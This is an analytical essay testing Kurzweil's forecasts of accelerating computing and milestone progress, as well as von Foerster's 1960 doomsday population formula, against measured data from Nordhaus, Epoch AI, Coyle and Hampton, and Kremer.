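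Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillionfold between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline coming after a break in the trend around 1944. Before then, the fitted decline is 0.6% a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of Kurzweil's curve, where a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 makes computing about 10,000 times cheaper. Nordhaus's fitted trend makes it only about ten times cheaper over the same period.

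The two series don't measure quite the same thing, since Nordhaus includes operating costs and didn't limit himself to famous machines. He also warns of large errors before 1945, and he had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940. But the case for a double exponential depends as much on the slow early decades as on the later ones. If prices hardly moved until the war and then fell fast, the growth rate jumped once rather than rising gradually for a century, as a double exponential would require.

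After the war, Nordhaus's figures roughly agree with Kurzweil's. The doubling time was about a year and a half in the decade after 1945, more than three years from 1975 to 1985, and about a year from 1985 to 2006. The slowdown between 1975 and 1985 may have been one S-curve levelling off before the next began, but Nordhaus couldn't find the cause.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that people had stretched the law far beyond Moore's original assumptions, extending it from the cheapest way to make a chip to processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development. Sources on computing history support his view that people quote the law loosely. Kurzweil writes that Moore said in the mid-1970s that transistor counts doubled every 24 months, while Nordhaus writes that Moore forecast a doubling every 18 months. The economist Arnold Kling argued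 in *The Pessimist* that if the true doubling time is closer to three years, Kurzweil's forecasts are much too early.

Whether three years is right depends on whether the price is for a whole computer or for computation alone. Between 1990 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals halved about every four years. Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computation halved about every 14 months over nearly the same period. Part of the reason for the difference is that the price of a computer covers much more than computation. Nordhaus notes that an $809 Dell in late 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered the disk drive, case, software and so on. Kurzweil was explicitly tracking calculations per dollar, so Tuomi's criticism of Moore's law doesn't by itself undermine the chart. For the 1990s, Nordhaus's measurements support the yearly doubling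 that Kurzweil reported.

### The equations behind the curve

Kurzweil also offered a model of why the curve should bend upward. It has two main quantities, the power of computers per dollar, $V$, and the world's knowledge of how to build them, $W$. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, because better computers help people design the next ones:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V.$$

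Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t},$$

so knowledge grows exponentially, and computer power with it. To get the extra acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, $N$, which grows at its own exponential rate. New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, which is power per dollar times dollars:

$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3 e^{c_4 t}\, W.$$

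The growth rate of $W$ is whatever multiplies $W$ on the right-hand side. It was a constant in the first version and is now an exponential, which makes the growth double exponential by definition. Starting from $W_0$, the solution is

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4 t} - 1\right)\right).$$

The solution printed in the 2001 essay has the form $(a^{bt})^{ct}$, which equals $a^{bct^2}$ because the exponents multiply. The growth rate of this expression rises linearly, as in Ord's example of monthly growth, so it isn't a double exponential, even though the essay calls it one. Kurzweil's assumptions do imply a double exponential, and his 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives a solution of that form.

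All the extra acceleration in this model comes from spending. If $N$ stopped growing, the equation would reduce to the first one, and growth would be simply exponential.

The model also rests on a premise, unstated in the essay, that knowledge never gets harder to find. The constant $c_2$ is the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing yields, and it stays the same however much people already know. If the yield were instead inversely proportional to existing knowledge, so that doubling knowledge made each discovery twice as hard, $W$ would cancel from the right-hand side. Knowledge would then grow linearly with constant spending and only exponentially with exponential spending, which is one level of acceleration less in each case. We can't tell from the chart which version will apply to the next decade.

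Kurzweil calls his first equation conservative, because innovations usually multiply computer power rather than add to it. But taking that seriously changes the kind of growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the same two letters and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer power, so that $V = e^W$. When a fixed number of humans do the research at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all of it, at a rate proportional to their speed, the equation becomes

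$$\frac{dW}{dt} = e^W, \qquad V = \frac{1}{t^* - t},$$

which is a hyperbola and reaches infinity at $t^*$.

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix works through several such solutions, including the one for $dW/dt = W^2$. It sets them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far match a double exponential. The second reason matters more, because small changes in the assumptions turn the result from a straight line into a singularity. The equations therefore can't be evidence for any particular shape, but they show what sort of process could produce the one Kurzweil saw in the data.

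### The fitted formula and what it predicts

The forecasts come from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

$$\text{calculations per second per \$1,000} = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} \,-\, 11}.$$

This formula is a true double exponential. It gives about $10^{9.4}$ (2.5 billion) for 2000, $10^{12}$ for 2010, $10^{15}$ for 2020 and $10^{17}$ for 2026. The growth rate itself grows by a factor of 3.4 each century, or about 1.2% a year. Kurzweil describes it as "growing slowly, but nonetheless exponentially". By the formula, the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and 14 months in 2000, and it should be between 10 and 11 months now.

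If ability meant calculations per dollar, the near-vertical rise would need a doubling about every five weeks. The doubling time in Kurzweil's formula shortens slowly and doesn't reach five weeks until shortly after 2200, when $1,000 would buy more than $10^{230}$ calculations per second. No physical computer could do that, and Kurzweil himself expects matter and energy to impose limits within a couple of centuries. So even if the fit had held perfectly, falling hardware prices would never have produced a near-vertical rise. The rise would need another cause, such as the feedback loop in AI research.

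Kurzweil's formula did not continue to fit the data. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton of the University of Cambridge extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard speed tests and the launch prices of processors. For ordinary processors, the cost of computation fell by about two orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2022, or nearly three on tests where doing many tasks at once raises the score. Under Kurzweil's formula, it would have fallen by more than six orders of magnitude.

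The table compares measured doubling times with the formula's value for the middle of each period. (Nordhaus gives his rates in natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton give theirs in base-10 logarithms, so the percentages printed in the two papers aren't comparable until someone converts them.)

| Period | Hardware | Source | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
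| 1945–1955 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | Nordhaus | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | Nordhaus | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | Coyle and Hampton | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 | 1.1 |
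| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the stall. It is an average of four tests, and on one of them the cost of computation rose. Coyle and Hampton think that rise may partly reflect demand from AI and other heavy users. On the two tests where parallel processing helps, the doubling time was six or seven years.

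The well-known cause of the first slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling in about 2004. Until then, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without using more power. Afterward, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds, so they added more processing cores to each chip instead. Extra cores help only with jobs that can be split into parallel pieces.

Training a neural network is such a job, and it offers some support for Kurzweil's succession argument. Chipmakers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video and games, but the chips also suited machine learning, and researchers began using them for it around 2010. Chips designed for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units, came later. As gains from ordinary processors slowed, these newer chips kept price-performance growing much faster than ordinary processors could have. However, they are still integrated circuits,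 so they are arguably a late stage of the fifth paradigm rather than the sixth. Their price-performance has also grown more slowly than that of ordinary computers in the 1990s, which doubled every year, whereas a double exponential requires the growth rate to rise.

### One human brain for $1,000

In the essay, Kurzweil put the computing capacity of a human brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. The formula reaches that level in late 2023. Elsewhere in the essay, he says personal computers will reach it by around 2020.

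To check the forecast, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. A chip works faster with shorter numbers, and AI typically uses numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each chip's peak speed, as specified by its maker, by the length of the numbers in bits to get bit-operations per second. It then divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. In 2025 dollars, a dollar bought an average of $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ by the end of 2025.

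At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, or half as many with 16-bit numbers. The formula gives $1.1 \times 10^{17}$, roughly 600 times the 8-bit figure. Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most spending on AI chips in late 2023, cost about $30,000 that year and could do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit calculations per second. That is a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, at 30 times the $1,000 he used.

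Most of the error comes from growth that slowed after 2000, and the rest from the acceleration that the double exponential assumes but that never came. If price-performance had kept the formula's pace for 2000, doubling about every 14 months, $1,000 would have bought nearly $8 \times 10^{15}$ calculations per second by the end of 2025. That is about 14 times less than the formula gives but still more than 40 times the 8-bit figure.

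Several adjustments could narrow the gap. Accounting for inflation would nearly halve it, because Kurzweil's $1,000 is presumably in dollars of about 2000, which have since lost almost half their value. Epoch AI's average also includes Nvidia's large profit margins. The cheapest computing in its data comes from Google's TPU v6e chip, priced at what Google pays to have it made. At that price, $1,000 buys about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ 8-bit calculations per second, still only 1/44 of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain. Other corrections would widen the gap, because Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip and its module, not the rest of the server, and real programs rarely reach the peak speed.

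Kurzweil's own adjustment for neural networks could make his forecast hold, but applying it in full would count much of the saving twice. His projections from 2000 onward assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, especially on partly analog electronics. Multiplying the 8-bit figure for the end of 2025 by 100 gives $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, almost exactly one brain. But the measured figure already includes much of that saving, because AI chips are specialized for neural networks and short number formats are one of the main ways they save money. It is also unclear how Kurzweil used the factor, since the printed formula reaches $2 \times 10^{16}$ in 2023 without it.

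Urban's version of the forecast is simpler. He took the brain as $10^{16}$ calculations per second and wrote on Wait But Why that $1,000 computers had reached a trillionth of human level in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, which put them on course for human level by 2025. A thousandfold gain per decade is a doubling every year, so the series is exponential without acceleration. Reaching human level by 2025 required another thousandfold gain. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre chips became about 37 times more cost-effective between the P100 in 2016 and the GB300 in 2025. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a 57th of Urban's estimate for the brain, measured in 8-bit calculations.

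If Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year continues, $1,000 should buy computing power equal to Urban's estimate for the human brain in about 2036, and to Kurzweil's in about 2038. The trend is based on only 12 quarters, and the growth rate depends on which of them are measured. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year, in line with Kurzweil's yearly doubling, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

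### How much computing is a brain?

The forecasts also depend on Kurzweil's figure of $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second for the human brain, which nobody has measured. He multiplied three rough figures: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In the 2005 appendix he lowered the result to $10^{16}$, for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about $10^{19}$, because each signal would then need about 1,000 calculations.

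The fullest study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and compared four methods of estimation. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ floating-point operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

One of the four methods counts what the brain's parts do, as Kurzweil did, and shows why the estimates vary. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Neurons fire on average perhaps once every one to ten seconds, so between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. If each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations to imitate, imitating the brain takes between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. The number of operations per signal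 is the hardest to narrow, because it depends on how much of the chemistry inside a synapse matters for thinking and how much only keeps the cell alive. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second in every connection, far above the average firing rate, which is largely why his total, which he called "conservatively high", is so much higher than $10^{15}$.

The table gives the cost of enough AI chips to match each estimate, at Epoch AI's average price for the end of 2025.

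| Estimate | Calculations per second | Cost with 8-bit numbers | Cost with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | $10^{15}$ | $5,700 | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | $57,000 | $114,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $114,000 | $229,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, every neuron in detail | $10^{19}$ | $57 million | $114 million |

Kurzweil argued that the choice hardly matters, because on a steep enough curve even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the date by relatively few years. A tenfold increase currently takes about three years on his formula, but nearly six on the measured trend. At the measured rate, the range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ covers more than 20 years of progress. If the low end is right, $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing well before 2023.

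In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil extended the chart to 2023 and used a lower estimate for the brain, about $10^{14}$. This estimate makes the date in his 2001 forecast nearly right, since $1,000 bought about $7 \times 10^{13}$ 8-bit calculations per second in early 2023. The lower estimate may well be the better one, and Carlsmith's work makes it quite plausible. But it can't count in favour of the 2001 forecast, which was based on a higher estimate. With $10^{14}$, the original formula would have given a date of about 2017, again several years too early.

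### Hardware and software

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence and said that the software was even more important. He thought the most compelling way to get that software was to copy the brain, eventually by sending blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries to scan it from inside. He expected such robots by 2030. The AI systems of 2026 got their abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from copying the brain.

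The cost of running language models has also fallen much faster than the cost of computing hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, hardware accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from things such as better algorithms, smaller models and price competition.

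The $1,000 price matters less for AI than for household computers because it represents what a consumer might pay. An AI company that wants a brain's worth of computing can spend $114,000, or many thousands of times that. AI companies have spent on this scale, and Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips got cheaper.

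## Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the first cells to the computer

Kurzweil's chart of computing power covers about a century. He drew another, "Countdown to Singularity", to show that his law held for evolution over some four billion years, long before anyone built a machine (Kurzweil, 2005, *The Singularity Is Near*). The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic.

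The events run from the origin of life to the personal computer, by way of the Cambrian explosion (when most major animal groups appeared), the first mammals, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing and printing. By Kurzweil's dates, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points in between fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil also printed a version with a linear time axis, on which nearly all the events are bunched at the right-hand edge.

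Kurzweil argues that the line doesn't depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got a thicker band of points along the same line.

### The fifteen lists

Modis, the physicist who objected to the knee in Kurzweil's curve, had compiled the lists, and he thought much less of them than Kurzweil did. In his 2006 review, Modis says he collected fourteen and tried, without much success, to keep them independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses; the other twelve lists heavily influenced both. Some of the data came from weak sources, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class, and only Sagan's list covered the whole span with dates. Kurzweil then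 added a fifteenth list, the average that Modis had published of thirteen of the others.

To get that average, Modis had pooled all 302 events and looked for clusters. He found 28 "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet, which Kurzweil also plotted.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failed missions to Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. But Kurzweil's line can appear even when the events are chosen honestly.

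### How a steady history can produce the line

Suppose each event on a list is a fixed fraction $q$ as old as the one before it. If an event's age is $a$, the next event's age is $qa$, and the gap between them is

$$g = a - qa = (1-q)\,a, \qquad \log g = \log a + \log(1-q).$$

Kurzweil's milestones fall close to a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. So will any list with about the same number of events in each tenfold stretch of the past, such as 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, whatever the reason for the spacing.

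Imagine a country where exactly one notable thing happens every year for 10,000 years, and all of them are equally important. A chronicler can't list them all, so she gets choosier as she goes back, and an event's chance of making her list is inversely proportional to its age. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 years ago contains ten times as many events as the stretch from 10 to 100 years ago, but each has on average a tenth of the chance. She therefore keeps about the same number from both. If that number is two, her list might look like this:

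| Years ago | Years to the next event on the list | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | – | – |

Her points fall on a nearly perfect line when plotted on Kurzweil's axes. The time between events seems to have shrunk from 7,000 years to two years, although the country's pace has never changed.

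The canonical milestones have the same spacing. In the appendix where Modis dates all 28, the eight tenfold stretches between 100 years ago and 10 billion years ago contain 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3 milestones. For each of the oldest 26, the gap to the next milestone is between 35% and 75% of its age. The difference between 35% and 75% is only a third of a tenfold step on an axis that covers nine, so the points were almost certain to fall close to the line.

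Such lists include fewer events from the distant past for several reasons besides memory. One canonical milestone covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, while taming fire and learning to start one count as two milestones. The later biological entries follow our own branch of the tree of life, including the first orangutan and the split between humans and chimpanzees. Modis also used logarithmic time intervals to look for his clusters, which makes it easier to find clusters evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

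Modis eventually raised the objection to his own work. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He conceded that fading memory alone could explain the pattern.

The invented country shows only that the line can appear without any acceleration. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, while telephones have changed within twenty years. But the chart can't separate real acceleration from the habits of the people who chose the milestones, so its slope doesn't measure how fast progress has sped up.

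### Extending the line to today

Kurzweil's line stops at the personal computer, about 30 years before he published the chart. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the time of writing. He wrote that if the trend had continued, the Singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away".

Kelly reproduced Drum's chart in his essay on The Technium and extended the argument. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who drew the graph. The same would have been true when the first cities appeared or when radio was invented. Kelly concluded that such a chart always puts the singularity in the present.

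Kurzweil told Drum by email that it is not valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. When Kelly also extended the line, Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid" and said the graphs were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred.

He is right about the extension. Equal steps along the time axis lead from 100 years ago to 10 years, one year, five weeks and four days ago, but never reach today. Tomorrow cannot be plotted because it would be a negative number of years ago, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Taken literally, the extended line would also mean that an event as important as the printing press happened a week ago and was followed by another within a few days.

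But the same reply means that the chart can't support any forecast, despite its title, because it has no room for the future. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* instead traces Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much computing power it would take to transform society.

### Two lists with no source in common

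A better defence of the milestones is that researchers working independently found the same pattern. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites separate calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers that all put a turning point around the middle of this century. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018) makes the most detailed comparison in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He couldn't trace the source of Kurzweil's own list, so he compared Modis's milestones with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov.

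Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew about the other. They shared no sources, and 27 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists or in Russian translation. Panov's list has 20 events and Modis's has 27 (excluding the Big Bang). Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both lists.

Korotayev divided one by each gap to get a rate of milestones per year, and then fitted a curve to each list:

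$$\text{Modis: } \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}, \qquad \text{Panov: } \frac{1.886}{2027 - t},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. Both curves are hyperbolas, and each accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Kurzweil had described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev points out that the rate in fact doubles every time the distance to the final date halves, which makes it hyperbolic. His version also avoids Kurzweil's objection to Drum, because it uses calendar dates and lets the data choose the endpoint.

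Shared recency bias would produce most of this striking agreement. If the gap after each event is about half the event's age, the rate is about 2 divided by the age, which gives the shape of both curves and the 2 in both numerators. The numerators would differ noticeably only if one compiler had kept many more events than the other per tenfold stretch of time. The endpoints of 2027 and 2029 lie within a few decades of when the two men made their lists, which is close to "now" on a scale of billions of years. Separate sources protect against copied mistakes but not against a shared point of view, and both men were looking back from about 2000.

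A list of milestones written in another century would test whether fading memory produced the pattern. Deleting the recent events and fitting the curve again wouldn't, because someone looking back from 2000 also chose the older ones. If Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's milestones described history itself, the gap between milestones just before 1800 would have been about 110 years. A good list from 1800 would then contain at most one or two milestones from the previous century, and its line would level off on the right. If fading memory produced the pattern, the list would include events from 50, 20 and 5 years before 1800, and its line would keep going down, as Kelly assumed Franklin's would.

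Lanier recalls a similar list from the 1960s. The American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights seemed to arrive faster and faster, heading for a singularity in about 1969. This is only a recollection, since nobody drew the graph at the time, but it fits the explanation that memories of older events fade.

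The closeness of the two dates also depends on the fitting method. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the same kind of curve to the same two lists and got dates 42 years apart instead of two. They attribute much of the uncertainty to where a dataset ends. Citing a 1960 study of population growth, they note that Charlemagne would have put the singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon only 30. A slide in Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, lists another estimate, 2004, under the names of Panov and Diakonov.

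| Analysis | List | Curve | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis | Exponential in milestone number | Next milestones in 2009 and 2015, infinite change by about 2023 |
| Modis | Modis | S-curve | Next milestones in 2033 and 2078 |
| Korotayev | Modis | Hyperbola | Singularity in 2029 |
| Korotayev | Panov | Hyperbola | Singularity in 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis | Hyperbola | Singularity in 2058, give or take 18 years |
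| Bellina and colleagues | Panov | Hyperbola | Singularity in 2016, give or take 3 years |

Modis's two forecasts come from his 2012 chapter. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving that time therefore doubles the change. He plotted the change against the milestone's number, not its date. The exponential he fitted is another hyperbola in calendar time, because gaps between milestones that keep shrinking by the same factor add up to a finite total. By 2022 his curve required a new milestone every six days.

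That forecast has plainly failed, but its failure is not much evidence for the S-curve. Modis calls his own reasons for preferring the S-curve weak. The curve grows fastest in the mid-1990s, at the end of his data, as S-curves fitted to early data tend to do. He also concluded that the universe will last about another 15 billion years, because S-curves are symmetrical.

Bellina and colleagues suggest how a real acceleration of this shape could arise. If new milestones come from combining old ones, each milestone raises the rate of further milestones by a fixed percentage, and the rate follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2058. They regard the infinity as an artefact of treating separate events as a continuous flow. When they calculate the events one at a time instead, they get milestones in 2045 and 2065, which continue past the 2058 singularity. But this version only postpones the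 singularity, because each interval is about a third shorter than the last. If the pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103.

The hyperbola that ends in 2029 is harder to check than it looks. Counting forward from the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, the formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis wrote in 2012 that no obvious candidate had appeared, but in 2026 deep learning is an easy choice, since its breakthrough came in 2012. Someone who wants the list to fit the formula can find events for the other dates too, though a sceptic can reject them all. Korotayev doesn't expect a runaway in any case, and thinks the final date more likely marks the point after which the pace of change will begin to slow.

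### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted forecast of progress does use a linear time axis. In his 2001 essay, he estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts (changes in the basic approach to a technical problem) was doubling every decade. He concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The total depends on how the doubling happens. If the rate jumps to twice its 2000 level at the start of the first decade, and doubles again at the start of each later one, the century adds up to

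$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460 \text{ years}.$$

If the rate rises smoothly, the total is

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\,(1024 - 1) \approx 14{,}800 \text{ years}.$$

Kurzweil seems to have used the steps, because he also says that a century of progress will take only 25 years. The steps give 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. With smooth doubling, a century of progress takes 30 years. If each jump came at the end of the decade instead of the start, the century's total would be only 10,230 years of progress. In all of these versions, the 21st century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th, because it comes ten doublings later.

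A different doubling time changes the total much more. If the rate doubled smoothly every 20 years, the century would contain about 900 years of progress. The milestones don't support a fixed doubling time. On Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's list, the rate took 500 years to double from its level in 1029, 250 years from its level in 1529 and about 15 years from its level in 2000.

The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. In computing, one year's progress at the rate of 2000 was roughly one doubling of speed per dollar. Between 2000 and 2022, the speed per dollar of ordinary processors rose by a factor of between about 100 and nearly 1,000, or seven to ten doublings. Counted in doublings, those 22 years brought seven to ten years of progress. If a year of progress is instead the amount of speed per dollar added in 2000, the same processors made between about 100 and 900 years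 of progress. Kurzweil's smooth doubling gives about 50 years, and the data don't show which count is right.

Counting paradigm shifts directly would be closer to what Kurzweil meant. He wrote in the 2001 essay that they were taking "only a few years". If that means four years, one should now occur roughly every eight months, and by 2100 every day and a half. Checking this would require a rule for what counts as a paradigm shift, and the milestone lists show how freely compilers decide what to count.

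The 20,000 years also don't imply a near-vertical rise in AI. A rate that doubles every decade increases by only about 7% a year. If getting from human-level to far-superhuman AI took 100 years of progress at the rate of 2000, it would fit into a single calendar year only from about 2066, or from about 2033 if it took ten. We can't tell from Kurzweil's forecast which is closer, because its years of progress don't measure what AI systems can do.

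## World population and output over thousands of years

People are easier to count than milestones, and for most of recorded history their numbers did follow a curve that runs to infinity. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published that curve in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted it to estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

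$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the calendar year. Since the exponent is almost 1, this is very nearly the simplest kind of hyperbola. Each doubling takes about half the time left before 2026.87. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7%.

The .87 corresponds to 13 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

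The table compares the formula with historical counts. The counts up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the later ones are rounded.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 2026 | 205 | over 8 |

One day before the population becomes infinite, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, which leaves each about two square metres of land. The 1960 paper predicted that its readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

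The formula underestimated world population until the early 1990s. Umpleby checked it in 1987 and titled his article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. But population growth had started to slow long before that. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required growth of 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Population was ahead of the formula when growth began to slow, so the total stayed near the curve for another 25 years and did not reveal the slowdown.

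Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted society to hold its population steady, which they said would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They didn't expect the population to become infinite, and Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that their paper was about society regulating its own numbers. The birth rate has since fallen to roughly the level they called for, as Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper had discussed taxing large families, but Cohen attributes the decline to people choosing to have fewer children.

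### More people, more ideas

Populations of animals that compete for a fixed supply of food grow more slowly as they become more crowded, so it is odd that human population growth sped up. The 1960 paper suggested that people can cooperate against nature because they can communicate, and that larger populations do this better. The economist Kremer turned this idea into a three-step model.

Output $Y$ depends on technology $A$ and population $p$, with a fixed amount of land:

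$$Y = A p^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, extra people on the same land add less and less. Income per person is $A p^{\alpha - 1}$. As long as it exceeds some subsistence level $\bar{y}$, population grows, until crowding pushes income back down to that level. Population therefore depends on technology:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Finally, every person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice the growth rate of technology:

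$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g p,$$

where $g$ is research productivity per person. Taking logarithms of the second equation, differentiating and substituting the third gives

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, p, \qquad p = \frac{1-\alpha}{g\,(t^* - t)}.$$

This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

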